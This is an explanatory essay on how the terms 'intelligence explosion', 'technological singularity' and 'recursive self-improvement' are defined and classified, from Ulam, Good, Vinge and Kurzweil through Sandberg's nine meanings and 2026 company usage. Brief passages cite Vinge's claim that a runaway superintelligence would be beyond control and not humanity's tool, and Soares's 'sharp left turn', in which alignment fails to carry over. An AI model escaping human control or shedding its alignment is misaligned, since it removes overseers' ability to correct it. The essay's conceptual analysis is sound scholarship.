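# Defining and classifying the intelligence explosion and the technological singularity

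## Where the two terms come from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability caused by machines improving the process that makes machines capable. The technological singularity is a looser family of ideas about technological change so fast or so deep that it ends the present human condition or people's ability to predict what comes next. The two terms began separately in 1958, when a mathematician wrote of a singularity in an obituary and a statistician spoke of an explosion in a lecture on artificial brains. The ideas merged only in the 1980s and 1990s, and many writers now use the terms interchangeably.

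For decades both terms described something remote, so loose definitions caused few problems. In 2026 AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems. People who agree on that still disagree on whether an intelligence explosion has begun, and on whether "singularity" is a fair word for what is happening. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly over the words themselves, because the founding texts make different claims.

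The word "singularity" comes from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on the mathematician and computing pioneer by a friend of 25 years. In a single sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue." Ulam does not date the conversation. He also does not quote von Neumann directly, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, though Ulam discusses von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata a few pages later.

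Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis. It means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the function has no limit there, not even infinity. Ulam does not say that he had this in mind, but on the next page he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting events as "a sort of analytic continuation," which means extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not. That procedure fails at a singular point. The sentence may therefore have been about extrapolation failing, although this is perhaps too neat a reading of a remembered conversation.

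### A machine that designs machines

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture that the statistician Irving John Good gave to IBM researchers in December 1958. He imagined a machine good enough to work on the design of a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

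Good had a separate reason to expect a sudden change. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size," so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favored work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989.

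The version that later writers quote appeared in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The core passage, which organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good reproduces, is only three sentences long. Laid out as an argument, with the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. (This is Good's definition.)
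2. People will build such a machine. (Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
5. Each better machine could do the same in turn, and the gains would not dwindle away. (Good does not state this step.)
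6. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

The claim that the machine could improve on itself is stronger than it looks, because people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are. It should therefore be able to design something better than itself, provided that something better is possible. One weakness is that Good compares the machine with a single person, while teams and whole industries design machines.

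Good's argument depends mostly on an unstated assumption that the gains don't dwindle. Suppose that a machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, that its successor scores 110, and that every later generation gains half as much as the one before. The scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on without ever reaching 120, so machines can keep improving machines indefinitely without an explosion. Good's three sentences also don't mention how long each round of design takes. If each round took ten times as long as the last, machines might still leave people behind, but "explosion" would be an odd name for the process.

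The loop in this argument, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more, is now called recursive self-improvement. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes an agent that studies the processes behind its own intelligence, improves them and creates a successor that does the same, until the sequence reaches some limit. A single machine does not have to do all of this alone, since a system that helps human researchers train the next system is also part of such a loop. Recursive self-improvement can go on without producing an explosion, as the dwindling scores show.

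Unlike either term, superintelligence describes a state. A system is superintelligent when it far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early and slightly stricter version, since it must far exceed humans in all intellectual activities. In his 1965 argument, superintelligence sets off the explosion, whereas many later writers treat it as the result. The 1958 lecture is closer to the later usage, because its machine only has to be "good enough" to design a better one. The difference matters in 2026 because it affects when an explosion could start. Someone who insists on the 1965 wording can say that it cannot start until a machine outclasses everyone at every intellectual activity, while someone who follows the lecture can look for it much earlier.

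Good touched on the limits of foresight. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In another passage that organism.earth reproduces, he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way." But he was describing what would follow the explosion, and his definition of it would hold even if everyone could foresee the outcome in detail.

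### How Vinge joined the explosion to the break

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, combined the two lines of thought. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he traced his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. Vinge writes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first published piece on the subject was a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*.

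In the passage the dictionary quotes from that column, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. History will then have reached "a kind of singularity," a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole, and the world will pass beyond human understanding. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. The passage describes a cause (superhuman intelligence) and a limit to prediction, but not yet a runaway increase in intelligence.

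Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected humans to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterward. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale.

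He supports this with an analogy. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would outpace humans by a comparable margin. The analogy makes a large jump in speed easier to imagine, but it provides little evidence on whether one jump leads to the next, a step Good also left open.

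Vinge openly drew on earlier writers. He quoted Ulam's sentence and observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Good had added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

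Besides intelligent computers, Vinge listed three routes to superhuman intelligence: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. None of these has to begin with a machine designing another machine, so a Singularity in Vinge's sense could begin without an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

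Vinge combined superhuman intelligence, runaway speed and a limit to prediction in his account of the Singularity, but he did not settle which of them defined it. In his 1993 paper, he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity," then some pages later says the essence is the "intellectual runaway." In a 1995 remark in *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point." These descriptions are not equivalent, since a single superhuman machine that nobody could improve on would fit the first but not the second.

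The claim of unknowability is the most doubtful of the three, and Vinge's own paper gives a reason to question its strong form. He distinguishes weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. He then uses strong superhumanity to make guesses about the world after the Singularity, including human extinction. If such guesses are worth anything, that world is not completely unknowable, and may only be much harder to predict than the near future usually is.

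### Kurzweil and exponential growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a far larger audience and changed its meaning again. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and its impact so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He writes at length about superhuman machines in the book, but his definition does not mention them. He expects people to merge with their technology, so that the line between human and machine disappears.

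Kurzweil proposes a mechanism, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage." This is a feedback loop like Good's, except that it runs through technology as a whole and, by Kurzweil's account, began long before computers. He uses the loop to explain why he expects the Singularity, not to define the term.

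Kurzweil's case rests on the difference between linear and exponential growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year reaches 110 after one year, 200 after ten and 400 after thirty. If it grows by 10 percent a year instead, it also reaches 110 after one year, but about 259 after ten and 1,745 after thirty. The two are hard to tell apart over a short stretch, and Kurzweil argues that this is why even experts project the current pace forward and underestimate later growth. He gives the example of a lake where lily pads double every few days. Seven doublings before they cover the lake, they occupy only 1/128 of it, less than 1 percent, so the owner goes on vacation unworried.

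Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century of progress at the pace of the early 2000s would take only 25 calendar years. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly, the answer is closer to 30 years. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress."

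His statement that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve," the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterward explosive, is also a problem, because an exponential curve has no knee. Where the curve seems to turn upward depends on where the chart ends. On a chart of the 10 percent example that ends at year 30, year 30 is the top of a steep climb. On a chart that ends at year 60, when the quantity passes 30,000, year 30 is less than 6 percent of the way up, on what looks like the flat part. Steady exponential growth therefore cannot by itself mark out a special period, and some other criterion is needed to determine when the Singularity begins.

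For Kurzweil, that something is the human observer. He writes that growth rates will stay finite but be so extreme that the changes will appear to tear the fabric of history, at least to people who have not enhanced their own minds. He keeps this view in the 2024 book, where he calls the Singularity a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend so radical a shift at their present level of intelligence. He expects it around 2045 and adds that people will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt. Kurzweil therefore treats Vinge's barrier to understanding as one that people can get past by changing themselves.

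Only Good, of the four authors, defines his term by a mechanism. Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's definition describe a break in human life, regardless of its cause, while Vinge ties a break in people's ability to foresee the future to a mechanism much like Good's. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* prints Ulam's sentence and Good's argument side by side and counts nine meanings in later use. Someone applying Good's definition in 2026 will check whether AI's work on AI is making the next round of that work more productive. Someone applying Ulam's or Kurzweil's will look for a break in how people live, and may find little evidence of one even if the process Good described is already under way.

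## Working out which meaning a text uses

Two people can agree that "the singularity is coming" and expect different things. One may expect economic growth to keep speeding up, while the other expects a single machine more intelligent than any person. Long records of population or economic output can support or undermine a claim that change is accelerating, but Sandberg points out that they probably can't settle anything about an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. A reader therefore has to work out which meaning a text uses before weighing its argument.

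Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature and gave each a letter.

| | Meaning | What "singularity" refers to | A proponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
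| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and become smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a smarter-than-human mind | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to foresee | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Valentin Turchin |
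| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Didier Sornette |
| H | Inflection point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up | Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | Progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

Several of these meanings can apply at once because they describe different things. Self-improving technology is a cause of growth, infinite progress is a possible shape of the growth curve, and the prediction horizon is a limit on how far ahead people can predict.

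The inflection point differs from the other meanings because it places the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends, which can produce strange-looking dates. Sandberg describes how D. J. LePoire tried to fit S-curves to discoveries in the subfields of physics. The midpoint was 1925, which would mean that physics has already had its singularity. This does not conflict with Kurzweil's date of 2045, because LePoire's date marks the start of a slowdown, while Kurzweil's marks a period of extreme speed.

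### Yudkowsky's three schools

Sandberg thinks three groupings dominate: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He drew partly on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had split singularity thinking into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky gives each school a core claim and a strong claim.

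- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which let a forecaster date future inventions fairly precisely.
- **Event horizon.** The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could. The strong claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about that future.
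- **Intelligence explosion.** The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The "more than one" adds the step Good left unstated, that the gains do not dwindle. The core claim is true whether or not they dwindle. If 100 improvements trigger 90 more, which trigger 81 more, and so on, the process yields about 1,000 improvements in all and then stops. If they trigger 110, then 121, the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

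Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Predicting anything about 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace when much faster minds are doing the work contradicts the strong explosion claim. A writer who projects a smooth curve well beyond the first superhuman machine, but also calls life beyond that point unknowable, has switched schools partway through, producing the kind of mixture Yudkowsky called "Singularity paste."

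The strong event-horizon claim is the same as Vinge's claim of unknowability, and Yudkowsky's illustration of it shows a further weakness. He writes that anyone who knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play at its level. But a poor player who cannot predict any of its moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win.

Yudkowsky also dismisses definitions that come without an argument, such as the inflection point. That seems a little harsh, since "technology is now developing as fast as it ever will" is a bold forecast with large consequences. Still, it is worth checking whether a text gives an argument, because attaching the word "singularity" to a date or a threshold is not in itself a reason to expect anything.

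### Superintelligence without acceleration, and the reverse

Some of the nine meanings imply others. Progress must accelerate to reach infinity in a finite time, so infinite progress implies accelerating change. An intelligence explosion among machines is a special case of self-improving technology, but it leads to superintelligence only if the self-improvement continues far enough. Weak machines could improve themselves rapidly and still run out of improvements just below the human level. Some pairs of meanings exclude each other, since the same quantity cannot, for example, both go to infinity and level off on an S-curve.

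Superintelligence and acceleration are independent. Sandberg's "linear takeover" model shows how superintelligence can arrive without acceleration. Human intelligence is a constant, X, and machine intelligence is Y(t) = a + bt, which starts far below X and rises by b every year. When machine intelligence passes X, superintelligence has emerged, and perhaps a new form of society with it (Sandberg assigns the model to meanings D and F). Progress stays at the same rate throughout, and no machine has to improve another.

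The crossing could still look like an explosion. Sandberg supposes that people notice differences in intelligence much more keenly near their own level than far below it. As an example, he lets a machine's apparent intelligence grow as e^(a + bt) while its real intelligence rises in a straight line. Take a human score of 10 and a machine that starts at 0 and gains 1 point a year:

| Year | Machine's real score, relative to a human | How intelligent it appears, relative to a human |
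|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 80% | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 120% | 739% |

Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly." An observer would be convinced that progress had sped up sharply around year 8, so reports of a sudden leap are weak evidence of acceleration unless they are based on a measure that does not depend on how impressive the machine seems.

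The economist Robin Hanson has a similar model, which shows why a reader should ask what is supposed to be accelerating. As intelligent machines get cheaper, they begin to replace human workers. The changeover takes perhaps a few years, and afterward the economy doubles in months. Hanson does not assume that technological progress speeds up as the economy grows. Sandberg calls this essentially a linear singularity but also classifies it as accelerating change. Both labels are fair, because economic growth jumps while the pace of invention does not.

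Acceleration without superintelligence has already happened. Several researchers fitted a hyperbola, a curve that eventually exceeds any exponential, to the history of world population and claimed a good fit. The fit failed after about 1970, but the growth rate had been rising for a long time before that.

### Where it happens and how fast

Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity may be local, when one system or small group gets far ahead of everyone else, or global, when the whole economy changes together. It may also be fast or slow, and he gives a range of possible timescales: those of computers, hardware development, human lives, and history.

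A writer who predicts "a fast singularity" may expect it to come from one system or from many contributors. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this at length, though both eventually expect very fast change, according to AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that one system would improve itself locally and produce a sudden jump. Hanson argued for a more gradual process with many contributors.

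### Sorting real passages

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), collects definitions published between 1965 and 2026, several of which use the word "singularity" in different senses. Hanson wrote in 2008 of an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, with a world economy that doubles every week to month instead of every 15 years. That is accelerating change, and probably a phase transition as well. The economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity in 2021 as the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in under four years. This is also accelerating change, but with a numerical threshold. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used "singularities" in 2019 for machine intelligence or economic growth that becomes unbounded in finite time, which is infinite progress. An economy could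 cross Nordhaus's threshold without having superhuman machines or approaching infinite growth.

Longer texts are harder because writers move between meanings. Vinge does so throughout his 1993 essay, as the main claims show when set beside Sandberg's letters:

| What Vinge writes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accelerating technological progress has been the central feature of the century | A |
| Technology is about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence | D |
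| Progress will be much faster once such entities drive it | A, as a result of D |
| This progress will include still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale | C |
| Large computer networks and their users may "wake up" as one superhuman entity | D and F |
| People will have to discard their models of the world | E |
| Science-fiction writers feel an opaque wall across the future | E |
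| The change is comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and a Post-Human era follows | F |
| The runaway will be beyond any hope of control | None of the nine |

Loss of control worries many readers most, but it has no letter because it is a claim about consequences, which could be true or false under most of the nine meanings. Infinite progress does not appear in Vinge's essay. He writes of an "exponential runaway," but an exponential curve is finite at every date.

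Sandberg's other two distinctions concern speed and locality. Vinge's Singularity is fast, since he expects it to outpace every earlier technical revolution. Vinge leaves open whether it is local. In one passage, a program surprises researchers who were only adjusting its parameters, and in another, the world's networked machines seem to wake up together.

The best clue to which meaning an argument depends on is usually a case that the writer refuses to count. Vinge gives two. Without superhuman minds, he writes, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, and he would not call that a Singularity. He also imagines a future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nobody can automate the design work needed to improve it further, so performance levels off and no superhuman intelligence emerges. He thinks people would see this as a golden age, though it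 would also be an end of progress. Accelerating change is therefore not enough for Vinge. He requires superintelligence, but his two competing statements of the "essence" of the Singularity leave it unclear whether he also requires an intelligence explosion.

Sandberg and Yudkowsky both list Vinge under unpredictability, and Yudkowsky calls that the original meaning of the term. This attribution fits Vinge's 1983 column and his 1995 remark in *Wired* better than his 1993 essay, in which the limit to prediction is a result of superhuman minds. A later author who cites Vinge could be drawing on any of these three texts.

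### Takeoff, superintelligence and other neighbors

"Takeoff" usually means the transition to superintelligence. AISafety.info describes a hard takeoff as quick and sudden and a soft takeoff as gradual, and treats "FOOM" as more or less a synonym for a hard takeoff. A takeoff can have any cause, so a hard one does not require recursive self-improvement. Human researchers could produce one by ordinary means, and Yudkowsky now thinks this may happen first.

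Conversely, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. He uses "slow" in a technical sense. In the definition Cunningham quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling would be startlingly fast compared with Hanson's 15 years, so a reader who takes "slow" in its everyday sense will badly misjudge the forecast.

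In the linear takeover model, AI reaches superintelligence without an explosion or a sudden jump. Recursive self-improvement can happen on a very small scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions an AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of the computing in a neural network. This discovery contributed to AI but did not set off an explosion. The writer Nate Soares uses the related term "sharp left turn" for a system that quickly learns to apply its abilities across many fields while its alignment with human aims fails to carry over. This need not involve recursive self-improvement.

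### What the companies mean by recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion in 2026, because AI companies use it in public statements about their progress. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for federal law, OpenAI used it to mean AI accelerating the development of AI, and saw "early signs" of it in today's systems. The same month, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Because the definitions differ, both statements could be true of companies at the same stage of progress.

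Usage varies even in writing about one company. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to a looser phrase in Anthropic's research agenda, about AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also co-wrote its June piece, uses both senses and names them in *Import AI 460* (2026). The "maximalist" version is an AI that autonomously designs its successor, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI labs. He thinks Anthropic's internal evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prosaic version has started there. He gives the maximalist version a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. By September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) was referring to "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI," which treats RSI as a matter of degree.

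METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI capabilities, published a note by two researchers that sorts uses of "recursive self-improvement" by what each requires. Some people count any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require full autonomy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. That is recursive self-improvement under the any-feedback definition but not under the full-autonomy one. The figure isn't enough to tell whether the growth definition is met, because it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much that work speeds up the next round.

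John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. If so, the any-feedback definition implies that recursive self-improvement has been happening for years.

Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement depends on whether AI does the work autonomously, rather than on how fast the results improve. Anthropic describes a future in which people still choose the research directions and judge the results, but AI does most of the rest and the gains compound. That could become an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. An AI that took ten years to build a slightly better successor, entirely alone, would meet the definition without an explosion.

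Ord deliberately uses the term recursive self-improvement "very inclusively." He covers cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system, and the gains may explode, raise the speed of progress by a fixed multiple or quickly fizzle out. Using the term this way doesn't assume an explosion, so whether one will happen can be analyzed separately, but readers learn very little from the statement "recursive self-improvement has begun." METR's researchers decided against using the phrase in a technical sense and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration."

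### Whether to give up the word "singularity"

Sandberg reports that some critics want to drop the word "singularity" because its overlapping meanings cause so much confusion. He also complains that the word has led people to assume the idea must involve a quantity going to infinity, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. AISafety.info notes that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much.

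The meanings of "singularity" can be separated, and Sandberg's list is the best evidence for it. Vinge's essay mixes them about as much as a text can, yet nearly every claim in it fits one of the list's lettered meanings. Abandoning the word would also not make the older literature any clearer, and new terms seldom catch on. Cunningham found that most terms coined in this field were never used again, while "singularity" is among the few that became shared vocabulary.

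Ord uses "singularity" only for a mathematical model whose curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it goes to infinity at a definite date. He notes that futurists have used the word for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone." His usage is precise, but it matches Sandberg's infinite progress, which hardly anyone expects to happen. Ord himself is not sure that anyone in the field expects it. The word in his paper therefore describes an equation and should not be read as a forecast.

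Replacing "singularity" with another term is unlikely to help much. "Recursive self-improvement" names a mechanism and sounds far more technical, yet it has acquired at least three incompatible definitions. Writers do better to state what they mean than to look for a clearer word. Readers can work out the intended meaning afterward only if an author has written enough to show it, and a headline announcing that "the singularity has begun" doesn't provide that context.

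## Deciding whether a definition names an event, a change or a scenario

Writers have defined the singularity and the intelligence explosion as events, as periods of fast growth, as claims about the future, and as descriptions of how the world might look in, say, 2040, often without noticing that these are different kinds of thing. Only events and periods can begin, so a headline announcing that the singularity has begun makes sense only if "singularity" means one of those. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether the singularity has started, if one means a particular moment and the other means a trend.

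Sandberg noticed part of this problem when he found people confused over which feature of a singularity matters: its resemblance to a point or event, its uniqueness in history, the nature of the overall process, or the long historical trend. These all concern things that happen in the world, but people also use "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" for a description of a possible future or a claim about the future.

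Most definitions fit one of four categories. An event is an occurrence that people can count and date. A change, or process, unfolds over time, has a rate and can be partly complete. A scenario describes one possible course of the future under stated assumptions. A hypothesis is a claim that is either true or false.

| Category | Test question | Example from climate science |
|---|---|---|
| Event | On what date did it happen? | The first September in which the Arctic Ocean is nearly free of ice |
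| Change | How far along is it, and how fast is it going? | The loss of Arctic sea ice |
| Scenario | Under what assumptions does it follow? | A world that goes on burning coal at today's rate until 2100 |
| Hypothesis | What would make it false? | Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by at least 2°C |

The questions work as tests because each sounds wrong when asked about the wrong kind of thing. It makes no sense to ask on what date a scenario happened, or what would make the melting of ice false. A definition that passes more than one test usually fails to distinguish a process from the moment it starts or ends.

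### Walking, climbing and reaching the top

Philosophers drew finer distinctions among ordinary verbs in the 1940s and 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) credits the classic typology, which has four classes, to Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler. The entry's examples are about a hiker named Anita, but similar examples about AI are easy to construct.

| Class | Anita | AI | How it relates to time |
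|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Walking uphill | Speeding up AI research | Goes on with no built-in end |
| Accomplishment | Climbing the mountain | Improving itself until it is superintelligent | Takes time and leads to an end, which it may not reach |
| Achievement | Reaching the top | Becoming superintelligent | Happens in an instant |
| State | Knowing the shortest way | Being superintelligent | Lasts, but it makes no sense to ask how long it took |

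An activity differs from an accomplishment in that doing it implies having done it. If Anita is walking uphill, she has already walked uphill, but if she is climbing the mountain, she has not yet climbed it. By the same reasoning, an intelligence explosion that is under way has already occurred, unless the definition includes an end.

AISafety.info's definition includes an endpoint, since it describes AI that goes on improving itself "all the way to superintelligence." Under that definition, a rise in capability that stalls before superintelligence is not an intelligence explosion. If a definition requires only a rapid rise in capability caused by machines improving machines, a rise that stalls after two years still counts. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on everything that happened in those two years and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion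 had occurred.

An explosion with no built-in end still differs a little from walking, because a short early part of it is not itself an explosion. Jarrar and Ceusters, in *Classifying Processes and Basic Formal Ontology*, give the example of cells clumping together, where the early part, in which the cells move closer, is not itself a clumping. Similarly, a week in which an AI system helps train its successor does not contain an improvement that builds on an earlier one. AI has to complete the cycle of improving AI at least once, and probably several times, before anyone can distinguish an explosion from an ordinary advance.

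Mourelatos (1978), in *Events, processes, and states*, corrected Vendler's scheme in two ways that matter for these terms. He argued that the classes apply to whole statements, not single verbs. "The company grew" describes a process, while "the company grew to a thousand employees" describes an event. He also argued that Vendler's classes are fitted to human action and are a special case of a more general division into events, processes and states. The general division therefore covers an intelligence explosion even if nobody carries it out the way Anita carries out a climb.

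The dictionary meaning of "explosion" therefore doesn't determine whether an intelligence explosion is an event or a process. Jarrar and Ceusters repeat the linguist Manfred Krifka's warning that these classes apply to descriptions, and that several descriptions can fit a single process. For example, "flying" and "flying from London to New York" can describe the same flight. Similarly, calling what AI companies are doing in 2026 an event or a process doesn't change what they are doing. So it is more useful to ask which category a particular definition uses than what an intelligence explosion "really" is.

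Counting also helps distinguish an event from a change. Jarrar and Ceusters describe a comparison that linguists draw with nouns: two portions of water make one larger portion, but two bottles of water do not make one larger bottle. Similarly, two consecutive years of acceleration make one longer acceleration, but two crossings of a threshold remain two crossings. Counting also bears on Sandberg's point about uniqueness. "An intelligence explosion" allows for several, so one might fizzle out and another follow ten years later, while "the Singularity," with its article and capital letter, allows only one. A definition of the Singularity by a threshold therefore has to specify the first crossing, because growth could rise past the threshold, fall back and rise past it again.

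### A process and its edges

Computer scientists face the same problem when they build ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things that exist, written so that databases can exchange information without mixing up those kinds. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is one of the most general, and the international standards body ISO (2021) adopted it as a standard. The Open Energy Ontology's *occurrent* entry reproduces BFO's definitions of a process and a process boundary. A process has parts that are spread over time, and it depends on something material. A process boundary is a part of a process that has no parts spread over time, so it takes up no time.

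Jarrar and Ceusters argue that no process is instantaneous, and they class instants such as midnight and the moment of a person's birth as boundaries. A word like "arrival" can therefore mean either the process of arriving, which takes a train a minute or so, or the moment of arrival, which takes no time. Likewise, "the arrival of superintelligence" can mean the years in which machines match people in one field after another, or the instant at which some machine surpasses people in the last remaining field.

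Under BFO's definition, a boundary is always part of some process, so a writer who defines the singularity as a point still has to say which process it belongs to. A point at which economic growth passes some rate and a point at which people lose control of machines would belong to different processes and could be decades apart.

The MSI Ontology's *Class* entry for process boundaries divides them into "fiat" and "bona fide" boundaries. A bona fide boundary exists whether or not anyone marks it, while a fiat boundary exists because people have agreed to draw a line. The entry's examples include the final separation of two cells, which looks bona fide, and the onset of REM sleep, which probably depends more on the judgment of the person reading the recording. Midnight is a fiat boundary, and people easily date things by it. Numerical thresholds for economic growth are also fiat boundaries.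 They give clear dates, but the economy need not behave differently just above the threshold than just below it.

The best candidate for a real boundary in an intelligence explosion is the point at which Yudkowsky's chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other. But it may be impossible to date the crossing as it happens. If 100 improvements trigger 99 more, and each later round shrinks in the same proportion, the tenth round after the start has about 90 improvements. If they trigger 101, and later rounds grow in the same proportion, the tenth has about 110. An observer with noisy data could easily miss the difference.

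### Scenarios and hypotheses

In futures studies, "scenario" is a technical term. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. It adds that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts." Under another definition, in a collection by the McGuinness Institute (2022), a New Zealand think tank, a scenario sometimes includes the pathway leading to the future it represents, so a description of the end state alone can also be a scenario.

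The IPCC separately defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, and a transition as the process of changing from one condition to another in a given period. A single climate scenario can include both. Likewise, a scenario about AI can include an intelligence explosion, either as an event or as a process.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) stays close to this technical usage. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, and describes intelligence explosion "scenarios" in which AI automates a growing share of AI research, the gains compound, and no lasting bottleneck appears. Under these conditions, the boost to research productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.

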